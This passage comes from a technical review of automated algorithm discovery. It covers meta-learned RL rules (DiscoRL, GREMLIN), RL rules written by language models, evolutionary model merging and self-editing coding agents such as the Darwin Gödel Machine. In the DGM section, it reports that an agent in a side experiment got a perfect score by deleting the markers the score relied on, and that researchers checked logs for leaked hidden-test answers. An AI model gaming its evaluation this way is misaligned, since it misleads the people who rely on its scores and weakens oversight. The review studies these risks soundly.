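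The meta-network takes in a short segment of an agent's life, made up of the agent's outputs, the rewards and the signals that an episode has ended. Like LPG, it works backwards through the segment and doesn't receive the raw observations. It returns the targets $\hat\pi$, $\hat y$ and $\hat z$. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), an outside reader's summary of the *Nature* article, simplifies the agent's loss to one distance for each output that the meta-network controls, plus an extra term:

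$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} + \sum_{x \in \{\pi,\,y,\,z\}} D(\hat{x},\, x_\theta)\Big]$$

Here $x$ stands in turn for the policy and the two free predictions, $D$ is a distance of the same kind as $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ trains $q$ and $p$. The meta-network returns a target for every output, which makes it more flexible than one that returns a single loss number. It can use a prediction about the future as part of the target for the present, and update the policy and the predictions together. The network is small by current standards. An unofficial copy in Asystemoffields' *disco-103* has 754,778 parameters.

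The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first it is a random update rule. A large population of agents then learns under it, each in its own environment. Let $J(\theta)$ be the expected reward of an agent with weights $\theta$, and let $J(\eta)$ be the average of $J(\theta)$ over the agents that the rule $\eta$ has trained. To raise $J(\eta)$, the outer loop estimates how it depends on each parameter $\eta_k$ of the rule:

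$$\frac{\partial J(\eta)}{\partial \eta_k} \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \frac{\partial \theta_i}{\partial \eta_k}\cdot\frac{\partial J(\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\Big]$$

The first factor measures how much one of the agent's weights, $\theta_i$, would differ if the rule had been slightly different. The second comes from an ordinary policy gradient and measures how a change in that weight would affect the agent's reward. Suppose a small increase in one of the rule's parameters would have raised the weight by 0.2 times that increase, and reward rises by 5 points per unit of the weight. That weight then contributes 0.2 × 5, or 1, to the meta-gradient. The full calculation adds these products over all the agent's weights and averages over the population.

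To compute the first factor, the computer differentiates back through a window of the agent's recent updates, as LPG did, and each update already contains a gradient. A plain implementation stores the agent's weights, the optimizer's state and all intermediate results for every step, so memory use grows in proportion to the length of the window.

Five members of the DiscoRL team published a way to reduce the memory and time this takes in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025). Because the matrix of second derivatives of a loss is symmetric, a row vector times that matrix gives the same numbers as the matrix times the corresponding column vector. Standard software computes the first product by running backwards through a calculation that itself ran backwards, and it has to store the intermediate results of both passes. The second product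 allows a forward pass in place of one of them, which needs no such storage. The change takes a few lines of code and keeps the gradient exact. In their tests, it cut memory use by more than a factor of ten and running time by up to 25%.

### DiscoRL's results

The team produced two rules. They discovered Disco57 using the 57 Atari games, and Disco103 using those games plus ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in 3D mazes and rooms.

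On Atari, Disco57 reached an interquartile mean of 13.86, higher than any published hand-designed rule in the comparison. This measure drops the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest, on a scale where random play gets 0 and a human reference player gets 1. Disco57 also needed less running time than MuZero, a strong DeepMind agent that plans ahead with a learned model of the game. However, the search had used these same 57 games, so the score shows how well a rule can fit its own training tasks. The other benchmarks are the test of meta-generalization:

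| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | Used in search; 13.86 | Used in search; similar score |
| ProcGen | Held out; above published methods | Used in search; higher score |
| Crafter, a survival game | Held out; competitive | Held out; human level |
| NetHack, a dungeon game | Held out; third place on the 2021 NeurIPS challenge leaderboard | Held out; higher score |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | Held out; below Disco103 | Held out; close to MuZero |

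The NetHack result is impressive because the agent had no hand-made subtasks or extra rewards for that game. Oh and colleagues add that the rule still works when it trains agents with far more parameters and data than the search used. The held-out games differ from Atari in their observations and available actions, so they are a harder test than new levels of a familiar game. But they are all still games in which the agent picks from a fixed list of actions. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* remarks that the article doesn't establish the same result for robotics or other continuous control.

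The DeepMind team concludes that discovery improves with the number, variety and complexity of the environments and with the total amount of experience. The results for Disco57 and Disco103 fit that conclusion but don't show how much each factor contributed, because Disco103 had both more varied tasks and nearly twice the computing time. Its search used 206 agents and 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, compared with 128 agents and 1,024 cores for 64 hours for Disco57.

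The search found the best Atari rule after about 600 million steps per game, or about 34 billion steps over 57 games. This equals three ordinary full-length training runs per game, which is few compared with the many experiments people run when they design a rule by hand.

As with LPG, the researchers examined what the agents had learned to predict. The free predictions often spiked shortly before large rewards, and they carried information about how random the policy would soon become. They also depended on different parts of the screen than the policy and value estimate did. When the researchers disturbed predictions about later steps, the current targets changed a lot, so the meta-network had learned a form of bootstrapping that no one had built in.

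People still chose DiscoRL's five outputs, the distance-based form of the loss, the targets for $q$ and $p$, and the method of computing meta-gradients. DiscoRL also uses a hand-designed value function alongside its free predictions, whereas LPG had no value function. DiscoRL is therefore strong evidence that a search can improve the core of a rule within a good human-designed framework, but much weaker evidence that a search could design the framework too. For example, the search could never find a reinforcement learning method that needed a sixth kind of output, because that method would lie outside the search space.

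### Tests outside DeepMind

DeepMind released the weights of Disco103, so other researchers can test it under conditions its designers did not choose. Unusually, its meta-network carries an internal state from one update to the next throughout an agent's life, which gives the rule a memory of how learning has gone so far. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) compared the normal rule with a version that reset this memory to zero after every update.

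The memory helped the rule work with different sizes of reward. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can disrupt a learning rule. In *Catch*, a simple game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball, the rule with memory scored at least 0.8 out of 1 with multipliers from 0.001 to 1,000. Without memory, it reached that score only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000. In a small version of *Breakout*, both versions worked at all five reward scales tested, so the benefit depends on the task.

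Another of Luo's experiments shows how easily such comparisons mislead. After an agent had learned *Catch*, Luo reversed the controls and measured how well it recovered. Disco103 led DQN by an average of 0.516 after the switch, but this lead came from how long old data stayed in use and had little to do with the rule. Both agents were also relearning from stored experience, and their stores had different capacities. When Luo gave them equal capacity, Disco103 trailed by 0.090, and when Luo emptied the stores at the switch, it trailed by 0.315.

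Disco103 had no clear advantage in exploration either. In *DeepSea*, an agent finds a reward only after a long series of correct moves. At a depth of 12 moves, Disco103 solved the task in 12 of 15 runs and A2C in 11. In a separate test at the same depth, A2C found the reward in all 15 runs and Disco103 in 11. Luo used small environments to isolate causes, so these results do not contradict the Atari scores. But they show that an agent with a high average over many games can still be ordinary at a particular skill.

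Disco103 came from environments with a single learner. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, paired it with a partner that was learning at the same time. A rising team score is hard to interpret in that setting, because either agent may have improved. Luo and Li therefore saved both agents before and after training and tested every combination. If $J_{10}$ is the score of the trained agent with the untrained partner, and the other subscripts follow the same pattern, then

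$$J_{11}-J_{00} = (J_{10}-J_{00}) + (J_{01}-J_{00}) + (J_{11}-J_{10}-J_{01}+J_{00})$$

The three terms are the agent's own gain, the partner's gain, and the gain that appears only when the two trained agents work together. In a short navigation task, the team improved by 1.066, but the agent's own gain was −0.119, meaning that the agent Disco103 had trained did slightly worse with its original partner than before training. The whole improvement came from the other two terms.

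When training ran eight times longer, to about a million steps, Disco103 overtook a multi-agent version of PPO both with its training partner and with unfamiliar ones. In *Overcooked*, where two cooks share a cramped kitchen, the PPO version scored 18.49 with its training partner but only 2.99 with new partners, while Disco103 scored 9.96 with new partners. Besides their learning rules, the two systems differ in network width, in how they estimate values and in how they reuse old data. Luo and Li ran controls for several of these differences, but other researchers have yet to confirm that the rule itself causes the advantage. Haomin Luo is an author of both studies.

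### Random games as a training set

If discovery depends on varied environments, then hand-made games may become the bottleneck. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, replaced them with random neural networks. In each generated game, one network determines how the state changes after each of four possible actions, and two more determine the reward:

$$r_t = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{a_t \neq \pi_{\text{anchor}}(s_t)\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, f(s_{t+1})$$

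The network $\pi_{\text{anchor}}$ picks one action for each state, and the agent loses half a point whenever it chooses another. The network $f$ gives the next state a score between −1 and 1. A rule would learn nothing useful from most random games, so Gaspard kept only those in which a variant of DQN clearly outperformed constant actions and simple repeating patterns. Sixteen of these games formed the training set for a rule with DiscoRL's design and random starting weights.

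The search ran for 225 million steps and about 616 GPU-hours, a tiny amount next to DeepMind's. The finished rule outperformed its untrained starting version on all 26 games tested: the 16 training games, four unused generated games and six games that people had designed. On the four unused games, it closed on average 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. On the human-designed games, the results were less even:

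| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

These numbers are averages over five agents, whose scores sometimes differed widely. In *Space Invaders*, three GREMLIN agents scored above 270 and two scored below 35. Since Gaspard ran the search only once, nobody knows how often it would succeed. The generated games also reward the agent at every step and always end after 128 steps, so they may provide little practice in working towards a distant goal.

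In the same table, Disco103 lost to DQN on four of the six games, including two Atari games used in the search that produced it. Gaspard's agents were small networks that received the console's memory contents instead of images and trained for only 4 million steps, whereas DeepMind trained large image-processing networks for far longer. A discovered rule can apparently lose much of its advantage when the agent's network, input and training time all change, even if the games stay the same.

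### Language models as rule writers

As with optimizers, language models can write the candidate rules as programs. Sygkounas and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus to write complete update rules. The models made each new program by rewriting one coherent part of an existing rule or by combining two parents. The system favoured parents that scored well but had dissimilar code, since combining two near-copies produces another near-copy. To encourage new ideas, the researchers banned value bootstrapping, temporal-difference errors and combining a policy with a learned value function.

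The system scored each candidate by training agents from scratch in five control tasks, five times each, and averaging the best results. One batch of 24 candidates took 600 training runs, and one generation took about 30 hours on four A100 chips. After ten generations, the best rules from GPT-5.2 scored between 0.65 and 0.69 out of 1, and those from Claude between 0.37 and 0.47.

The two winning rules, CG-FPD and DF-CWP-CP, both learn a model of the environment and plan a few steps ahead. CG-FPD then trains the policy to imitate the plans. On five tasks that played no part in the search, they compare with PPO and with SAC, another hand-designed rule, as follows (higher is better, including for negative scores):

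| Held-out task | PPO | SAC | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −3.2 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.4 |
| Swimmer | 95 | 88 | 248 | 220 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d | 3,163 | 4,595 | 1,604 | 1,298 |
| Pusher | −25.5 | −25.5 | −27.2 | −39.9 |

Apart from the large win on Swimmer, the discovered rules tie with the established ones or lose to at least one of them. The scores are also somewhat inflated. After the search, the researchers tuned each rule's internal settings separately for every task, including the held-out tasks, and they scored each training run by its best moment. In many runs, performance later fell. An outer score based on the best moment does not steer the search toward stable learning.

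In a follow-up experiment, the researchers added a learned value estimate, one of the ingredients banned from the search, to CG-FPD. Its best scores fell on all three reported tasks, but its results varied less from run to run. Sygkounas and colleagues concede that both winning rules recombine known mechanisms and contain no fundamentally new form of update.

DiscoRL has much stronger benchmark results than this search, but the two used different tasks and very different amounts of computing, so their scores do not show whether meta-gradients or language models find better rules. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* identifies a severe lack of comparisons between discovery methods across the field. A fair comparison would give each method the same environments, amount of computing and held-out tasks.

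## What does evolutionary model merging search over?

Evolutionary model merging searches over ways to combine the weights of already trained networks into a new network, looking for the combination that scores best on a set of questions. The merged network works straight away, while a discovered optimizer or reinforcement learning rule still has to train a network to produce a working system. It is therefore less clear that model merging has found a learner.

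### Adding up weight changes

Most specialized language models start as a general pretrained model, which somebody then fine-tunes, or trains further, on narrower data such as maths problems or Japanese text. Subtracting the base model's weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$ from those of a fine-tuned model $\theta_k$ gives the changes that fine-tuning made. A merge adds a weighted sum of these changes back to the base:

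$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_k \lambda_k\,(\theta_k - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Suppose a weight is 1.0 in the base model, 1.4 in a maths model and 0.8 in a Japanese model. The changes from the base are +0.4 and −0.2. With both $\lambda$ values at 0.5, the merged weight is 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.1, the average of the two models' values. With both at 1, it is 1.2.

The two changes partly cancel, which can damage both skills. A method called TIES first sets the smallest changes to zero. For each weight, it then picks the direction, positive or negative, with the larger total change and averages only the changes in that direction. Here it would keep +0.4 and ignore −0.2. Another method, DARE, deletes a random share of the changes and enlarges the rest to compensate.

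Averaging two unrelated networks usually ruins both, because their internal units are in different orders. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that models fine-tuned from one base keep their units in matching roles and stay close together. For two such models with losses $\ell(\theta_1)$ and $\ell(\theta_2)$, the average obeys

$$\ell\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\ell(\theta_1)+\ell(\theta_2)\big) \;\le\; \tfrac{K}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$$

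where $K$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. The possible damage grows with the square of the distance between the models, so long and divergent fine-tuning makes merging harder. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, adds that the weight changes behave roughly like gradients, so adding them resembles a training step on both tasks at once.

### Sakana AI's method

People originally chose the mixing weights by trial and error. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), Akiba, Shing and colleagues at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, automated the choice. Their method can search over the weights, the path that data takes through the layers, or both.

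To merge weights, evolutionary model merging gives each layer of each source model a mixing weight and a density, which is the share of weight changes kept after pruning. CMA-ES, an evolution strategy, randomly samples many settings of these numbers, builds a merged model from each, and scores it. It then shifts and reshapes its sampling distribution towards the settings that scored best.

Path merging changes which layers the data passes through and keeps the weights fixed. For example, data might go from layer 5 of one model to layer 20 of another. With two 32-layer models and a path of 60 steps, each step has 65 options (64 layers or none), which makes about $10^{109}$ paths. To reduce this number, Akiba and colleagues lined up all 64 layers in order, repeated the sequence three times, and evolved an on/off switch for each of the 192 positions. That leaves about $6 \times 10^{57}$ paths,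 which is still huge but workable for evolution. Since a layer may receive inputs unlike those it was trained on, the search also evolves factors that rescale the data between layers.

The combined version first merges weights and adds the merged model to the pool of sources, then evolves a path through that model and another one.

### Japanese maths and images

The main experiment was an attempt to produce a model that could solve maths problems in Japanese. It merged Shisa Gamma, a Japanese model, with two English maths models, WizardMath and Abel. All three have 7 billion parameters and were fine-tuned from Mistral 7B.

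Akiba and colleagues computed the outer score on 1,069 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, which they had translated into Japanese. They tested the merged models on 250 other problems from the same set. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The last column below is an average over nine Japanese language tasks.

| Model | Japanese maths (%) | General Japanese |
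|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| DARE with TIES, no search | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Best source after fine-tuning on the 1,069 problems | 43.2 | 55.9 |
| Evolved weights | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Evolved path | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Both | 55.2 | 66.2 |

The search clearly helped, since the same merging method scored 35.2 without it. But the search space was much smaller than the method's description suggests. More complex settings brought no notable gain with so little data, so the reported weight merge treats each source model as a single layer with two numbers, and CMA-ES searched over only six numbers in its 1,000 trials.

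In a second experiment, Akiba and colleagues merged Shisa Gamma with the language part of LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images. They left the image-processing parts unchanged. The outer score came from a Japanese set of questions about images, and the test used 500 other questions from that set. On ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer, LLaVA scored 14.3, the weight merge 19.7 and the combined merge 20.4. On 50 new questions about 42 images of Japanese subjects, LLaVA scored 41.1 and the weight merge 51.2. TIES without any search reached 46.5, so evolution accounts for only part of that gain.

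### Is this a search over learners?

A language model turns a task description into competent behaviour, so a merged model fits the definition of a learner used so far. The search scored models only on maths problems, but the weight merge also raised the average on a general Japanese benchmark from 66.1 to 70.5. About half of that rise comes from a maths task within the benchmark, but the average of the other eight tasks also rose, from 70.6 to 73.1. People can also fine-tune a merged model or merge it again, as Akiba and colleagues did in their combined version.

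The objection is that nothing in the search concerns learning. The outer loop scores each candidate on how it answers questions, without training it. The numbers the search finds describe one model and can't be used to train another, whereas DiscoRL's rule can train agents on games that weren't used to discover it. In this respect, merging is closer to ordinary training, except that it uses evolution instead of gradients and adjusts six numbers instead of billions.

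The merging experiments described here measure how well models answer, not how fast they learn. To test learning speed directly, researchers could train a merged model and its sources on the same new data and compare their progress. On present evidence, evolutionary merging is better described as a search over finished models, some of which are good starting points for further work. Using merged models in later merges can reach at most grade two of self-improvement, because the search procedure stays the same.

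### Can a merged model exceed its sources?

A merge might also be limited to what its sources can already do. The Japanese maths result is consistent with such a limit, even though the merge scored 55.2 and the best source scored 30.0. WizardMath solves 83.2% of GSM8K in English, and it scores low in Japanese both because its Japanese is weak and because reasoning in English counts as wrong. The merge combined maths from one model with Japanese from another, and it still solved a much smaller share of problems than WizardMath does in English.

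Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, found a similar trade-off when they merged an earlier version of WizardMath with AgentEvol, a model trained to act in environments such as a simulated web shop. WizardMath scored 74.2 on maths and 0 on shopping, AgentEvol scored 6.3 and 88.9, and the merged model scored 40.2 and 86.8. The merged model's average, 63.5, is higher than either source model's, but each source model still scores higher on the task it specialises in.

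Other merges did beat the specialists. When Abrantes and colleagues merged four image generators, the result matched Japanese captions slightly better than the best source did (84.85 against 83.97). It also came closer to real photographs on a measure the search had not used. In *MERGE³*, Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025) merged Italian, English, German and Dutch models and tested the result on translations of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The merged model outscored each specialist in that specialist's language, by 4 points in English and 19 in Dutch. The questions cover the same science in all four languages, so the merge may have combined knowledge that each source held only in part.

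A stricter test uses only questions that every source model gets wrong. In *Model Merging to Evolution*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) merged ten fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B, then improved the merged model by evolution with random noise. Of the questions that all ten sources had failed, the final model solved 13.95% on ARC, 9.46% on MMLU (a general knowledge test) and 2.26% on MATH (a set of competition problems). ARC and MMLU questions usually offer four options, so both scores are below the roughly 25% expected from blind guessing. The MATH score is harder to explain by guessing, but it is small, and any change to a model will turn some wrong answers into right ones. The analysis lacks the obvious control, the same count for a source model with a little noise added.

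Wang and colleagues also argue geometrically that if the mixing weights are positive and sum to one, the merged model lies in the region between its sources, and only something like noise can take it outside. The weights found by Akiba and colleagues' search summed to nearly 2, so their merge did not meet that condition. The multilingual merge also shows that a model between two others in weight space need not have an ability between theirs.

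Noise did little without a good merge to start from. When Wang and colleagues started from the best single source model, its score fell from 30.4 to 29.8 on a reading task and from 14.3 to 12.9 on MATH. Starting from the merge, the same procedure reached 37.0 and 15.45. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from what the source models had learned in training.

### Cheaper scoring and overfitting

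Scoring takes most of the computation, because every candidate must answer every question. Mencattini and colleagues estimate that a 1,000-trial search like Sakana AI's would take more than a month on one consumer graphics card. They cut the computation needed for scoring about fiftyfold by testing each candidate on a small random sample of the questions, about 2% in one experiment, and predicting its performance on the rest.

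The predictions use item response theory, a statistical method from exam design. If model $m$ has abilities $\gamma_m$, and question $i$ has difficulty $\beta_i$ and draws on abilities in proportions $\alpha_i$, then

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i\cdot\gamma_m+\beta_i}}, \qquad \gamma_m = \lambda_1\gamma_1 + \lambda_2\gamma_2$$

The second equation assumes that a merged model's abilities are a weighted sum of those of its sources, so only the two weights have to be estimated from the sample. In tests, this gave smaller errors than standard estimators. But it could misjudge the most interesting merges, those with an ability that neither source had. On Japanese maths, searching with the sample also found a less accurate model than searching with full scoring. Minut, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) released the tools as an open-source library, *Mergenetic*.

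A small scoring set also makes it easier to pick a model that was just lucky. *GeNeX* (2026) calls this validation overfitting and lists three conditions that worsen it: a small or unrepresentative set, many checks against it, and aggressive selection of the top score. Evolutionary merging often meets all three. Wang and colleagues and *EvoGM* (2026), another evolutionary merging paper, both use 200 questions per dataset to guide the search. At 50% accuracy, chance alone moves a score on 200 questions by about 3.5 points either way, so a search that keeps the best of many similar candidates will favour the lucky ones.

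Both therefore report results on separate test questions, usually 1,000 per dataset. As another check on their maths merges, Mencattini and colleagues merged an Italian model with itself, which gave the search the same chance to exploit the sample but no new knowledge to draw on. The score did not improve, which suggests that the gains from real merges came from the other model.

Separate questions do not help if the source models were already trained on the scoring set. Akiba and colleagues avoided GSM8K's training problems because open maths models had been trained on them, which made the scores unreliable. They also predicted that Automerger, a project that randomly merges models from the top 20 of a public leaderboard, would over time produce models that overfit the leaderboard's tests.

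### Populations and generations

Sakana AI's first method searched for one good recipe for merging models. Abrantes and colleagues instead keep an archive of models and merge them repeatedly. Each step picks two parents and a random point at which to split their weights, then mixes the parents in one proportion before that point and in another after it. The child enters the archive if it performs better than the worst model there.

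Without intervention, such a population soon fills with near-copies of its best member. To prevent this, the method splits one point per question equally among the models that solve it. If five models solve a question, each gets a fifth of a point, while a model that solves it alone gets the whole point. A mediocre model with one rare skill can therefore survive. The method also tends to choose a second parent that succeeds where the first fails.

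On maths and shopping, this method reached an average of 63.5, compared with 60.1 for an ordinary genetic algorithm and 49.1 for CMA-ES. Removing the flexible split points lowered the average to 61.2. Removing the rule for choosing the second parent lowered it to 63.0, but with three runs that difference could be chance.

Repeated merging eventually stops improving the models. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, started with three models based on Mistral 7B and kept merging the best performers. The best average score on three benchmarks rose from 66.28 among the original models to 66.84 in the first generation and 68.72 in the second, then slipped to 68.59 in the third. By then the parents' weight changes had a correlation of 0.95, so there was little left to combine. Choosing a less similar partner, with a correlation of 0.24, raised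 the best score to 69.06. They saw the same rise and plateau in the series of merges that led to a top merged model on a public leaderboard.

Merging can go further if new variation is added during the search. Abrantes and colleagues evolved a small handwritten-digit classifier from random weights, with accuracy comparable to CMA-ES and less computation, but they had to add random noise to the weights along the way. They left out the noise when merging large models, where random changes work poorly, so all the variation available to the search came from the source models' earlier training.

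## How does a coding agent rewrite itself?

A coding agent is a language model inside a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control code that let the model read files, run commands and edit software. Searches over coding agents edit the scaffold and keep the model's weights frozen, unlike model merging, which changes the weights and leaves the surrounding code alone. Because the scaffold is itself software, a coding agent can edit its own.

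The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), from Zhang and colleagues, is a search of this kind. Three related systems help explain it, and they differ mainly in which program does the editing.

### Three relatives

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a way of scoring that code, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is also a piece of code, so it can take itself as input. Its own score, $\hat{u}$, is the average result it achieves over a set of tasks:

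$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big), \qquad I_t = I_{t-1}\big(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L\big)$$

Here $I$ is the improver, $I_t$ is the improver after $t$ rounds of rewriting itself, and $L$ is the language model. Each task in the set $D$ has a starting solution $s$ and a scoring function $u$.

On a puzzle about finding a hidden rule in noisy data, the average score over five runs rose during the first three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. One improver that GPT-4 wrote also beat the original on five new tasks. It scored 75.1% on 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, compared with 21.2% for the original, but gained less than two points on a problem about placing facilities. Zelikman and colleagues say this isn't full recursive self-improvement, because the language model stays the same.

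*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) uses a separate program to do the editing. Its system, ADAS, has a fixed meta agent that runs on GPT-4 and writes task agents that run on the cheaper GPT-3.5. The meta agent reads an archive of earlier task agents and their scores, describes a new idea and writes it as a single function. The system then tests the new agent on a set of validation questions and adds it to the archive with its score.

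On a set of grid puzzles, the best of these agents combined three ideas from earlier agents that had not scored especially well at first. Hu and colleagues measured these results on questions the search had not used. In other experiments, the discovered agents beat hand-designed ones by 13.6 points on a reading test and 14.4 points on a maths test. The meta agent that wrote the task agents never improved, even as they did.

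Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, let a complete coding agent, SICA, edit its whole codebase. SICA keeps an archive of its earlier versions, and the version with the highest score always makes the next change. The score for a problem is

$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{t}{300}\right)\right)$$

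where $p$ is the benchmark result between 0 and 1, $c$ is the cost in dollars and $t$ is the time in seconds. An agent that runs out of time loses half of $U$. Speed and cost together make up half of the score, so a version can win without solving more problems.

Both SICA and the DGM use SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the agent receives a project's code and a user's report of a bug or missing feature, and must change the code to pass tests that the agent cannot see. SICA's score on 50 of these tasks rose from 17% to a best of 53% over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000. Robeyns and colleagues found that early ideas tended to shape later ones, so a poor first idea could spoil a run.

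| System | What changes | What makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | A short program that improves other programs | The latest version of the same program |
| ADAS | A function that defines a task agent | A fixed meta agent |
| SICA | A coding agent's whole codebase | The best version so far |
| DGM | A coding agent's whole codebase | Any version in the archive, chosen partly at random |

### One iteration of the DGM

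The DGM starts with a single agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. In each iteration, the DGM picks a parent agent from the archive and has it produce a changed copy of itself.

If agent $i$ solves a share $\alpha_i$ of its tasks and already has $n_i$ children that can edit code, its chance of becoming the parent is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

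The first factor is larger for agents with high scores, and the second is larger for agents with few children. For example, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. An agent that solves 40% and has no children gets a weight of 0.27, so it is nearly three times as likely to become the parent. Even the worst agent in the archive has a small chance of being chosen.

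OpenAI's o1 model then reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed, including the bug report, the attempted fix and the hidden tests. It proposes one general improvement to the agent, written as a feature request. The parent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carries out the request like any other coding task, but edits its own code.

Because o1 has access to the hidden tests, it could pass answers into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this. Such checks matter because an agent in a side experiment got a perfect score by deleting the markers that the score relied on, according to Sakana AI's project summary, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*.

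The new agent first attempts 10 tasks to check whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts another 50. If it solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts 140 more, for a total of 200. Running one agent on 60 tasks costs about $350, so testing in stages saves a lot of money on weak agents. Every new agent that can still edit code enters the archive, whatever its score, and the program discards the others. In the main run, 51.3% of new agents entered the archive.

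The DGM cannot change the rule for choosing parents, the tests or the condition for entering the archive. The instructions to o1 also lie outside the agent's code. An agent could in principle rewrite a script that trains its own model, but Zhang and colleagues left this for future work because training such models takes so much computing. Ren and colleagues note that changes to a scaffold are typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to a model, which makes them easier to study.

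### Results after 80 iterations

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 iterations on SWE-bench Verified, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. They also ran it on Polyglot, a benchmark of smaller programming tasks in six languages, where the agents used OpenAI's o3-mini to solve the tasks. To see which parts of the method mattered, they tried three reduced versions:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Polyglot, 50 tasks (%) |
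|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Best agent is always the parent, as in SICA | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Starting agent makes every change, as in ADAS | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the starting agent solved 14.2% of tasks and the best agent 30.7%.

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad change made every later improvement harder, and the score on SWE-bench rose by only three points. In the full run, the line of agents that led to the final winner included two, at iterations 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only immediate improvements would have abandoned that line.

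The value of self-modification is less clear. When the unimproved starting agent made every change, the score still rose by 19 of the 30 points. A search with a fixed editor therefore achieved most of the gain, and only the other 11 points are evidence for letting agents edit themselves.

The best SWE-bench agent differs from the starting agent in six main ways:

- It checks that its fix changes real source code and isn't empty, and tries again if the check fails.
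- It can view selected lines of a file.
- It can replace one piece of text without rewriting the whole file.
- It summarizes the conversation when the text becomes too long for the model.
- It produces up to three fixes, runs the project's existing tests on each, and picks the best, with a language model deciding ties.
- It shows the model its earlier attempts and their test results before the next attempt.

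These are sensible engineering changes, and people had already built agents that performed about as well on SWE-bench. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same Claude model. On Polyglot, however, the DGM did far better than Aider, an open-source agent whose developers had tested it on that benchmark for over a year.

### Does the improved agent work elsewhere?

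An agent's scaffold can run with a different model or on a different benchmark, which gives a direct test of meta-generalization. Zhang and colleagues compared the starting agent with the best agent from each search:

| Search used | Change for the test | Starting agent (%) | Best agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Model: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench | Model: o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
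| SWE-bench | Benchmark: Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot | Benchmark: SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| Polyglot | Model: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot | Model: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

The agent from the SWE-bench search transferred well to another model and another benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet it gained 40.5 points, more than with the model used in the search. On Polyglot it scored close to the 30.7% reached by the agent that the DGM developed on that benchmark. The starting agent did no better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the older Claude, which suggests that its poor tools limited both models.

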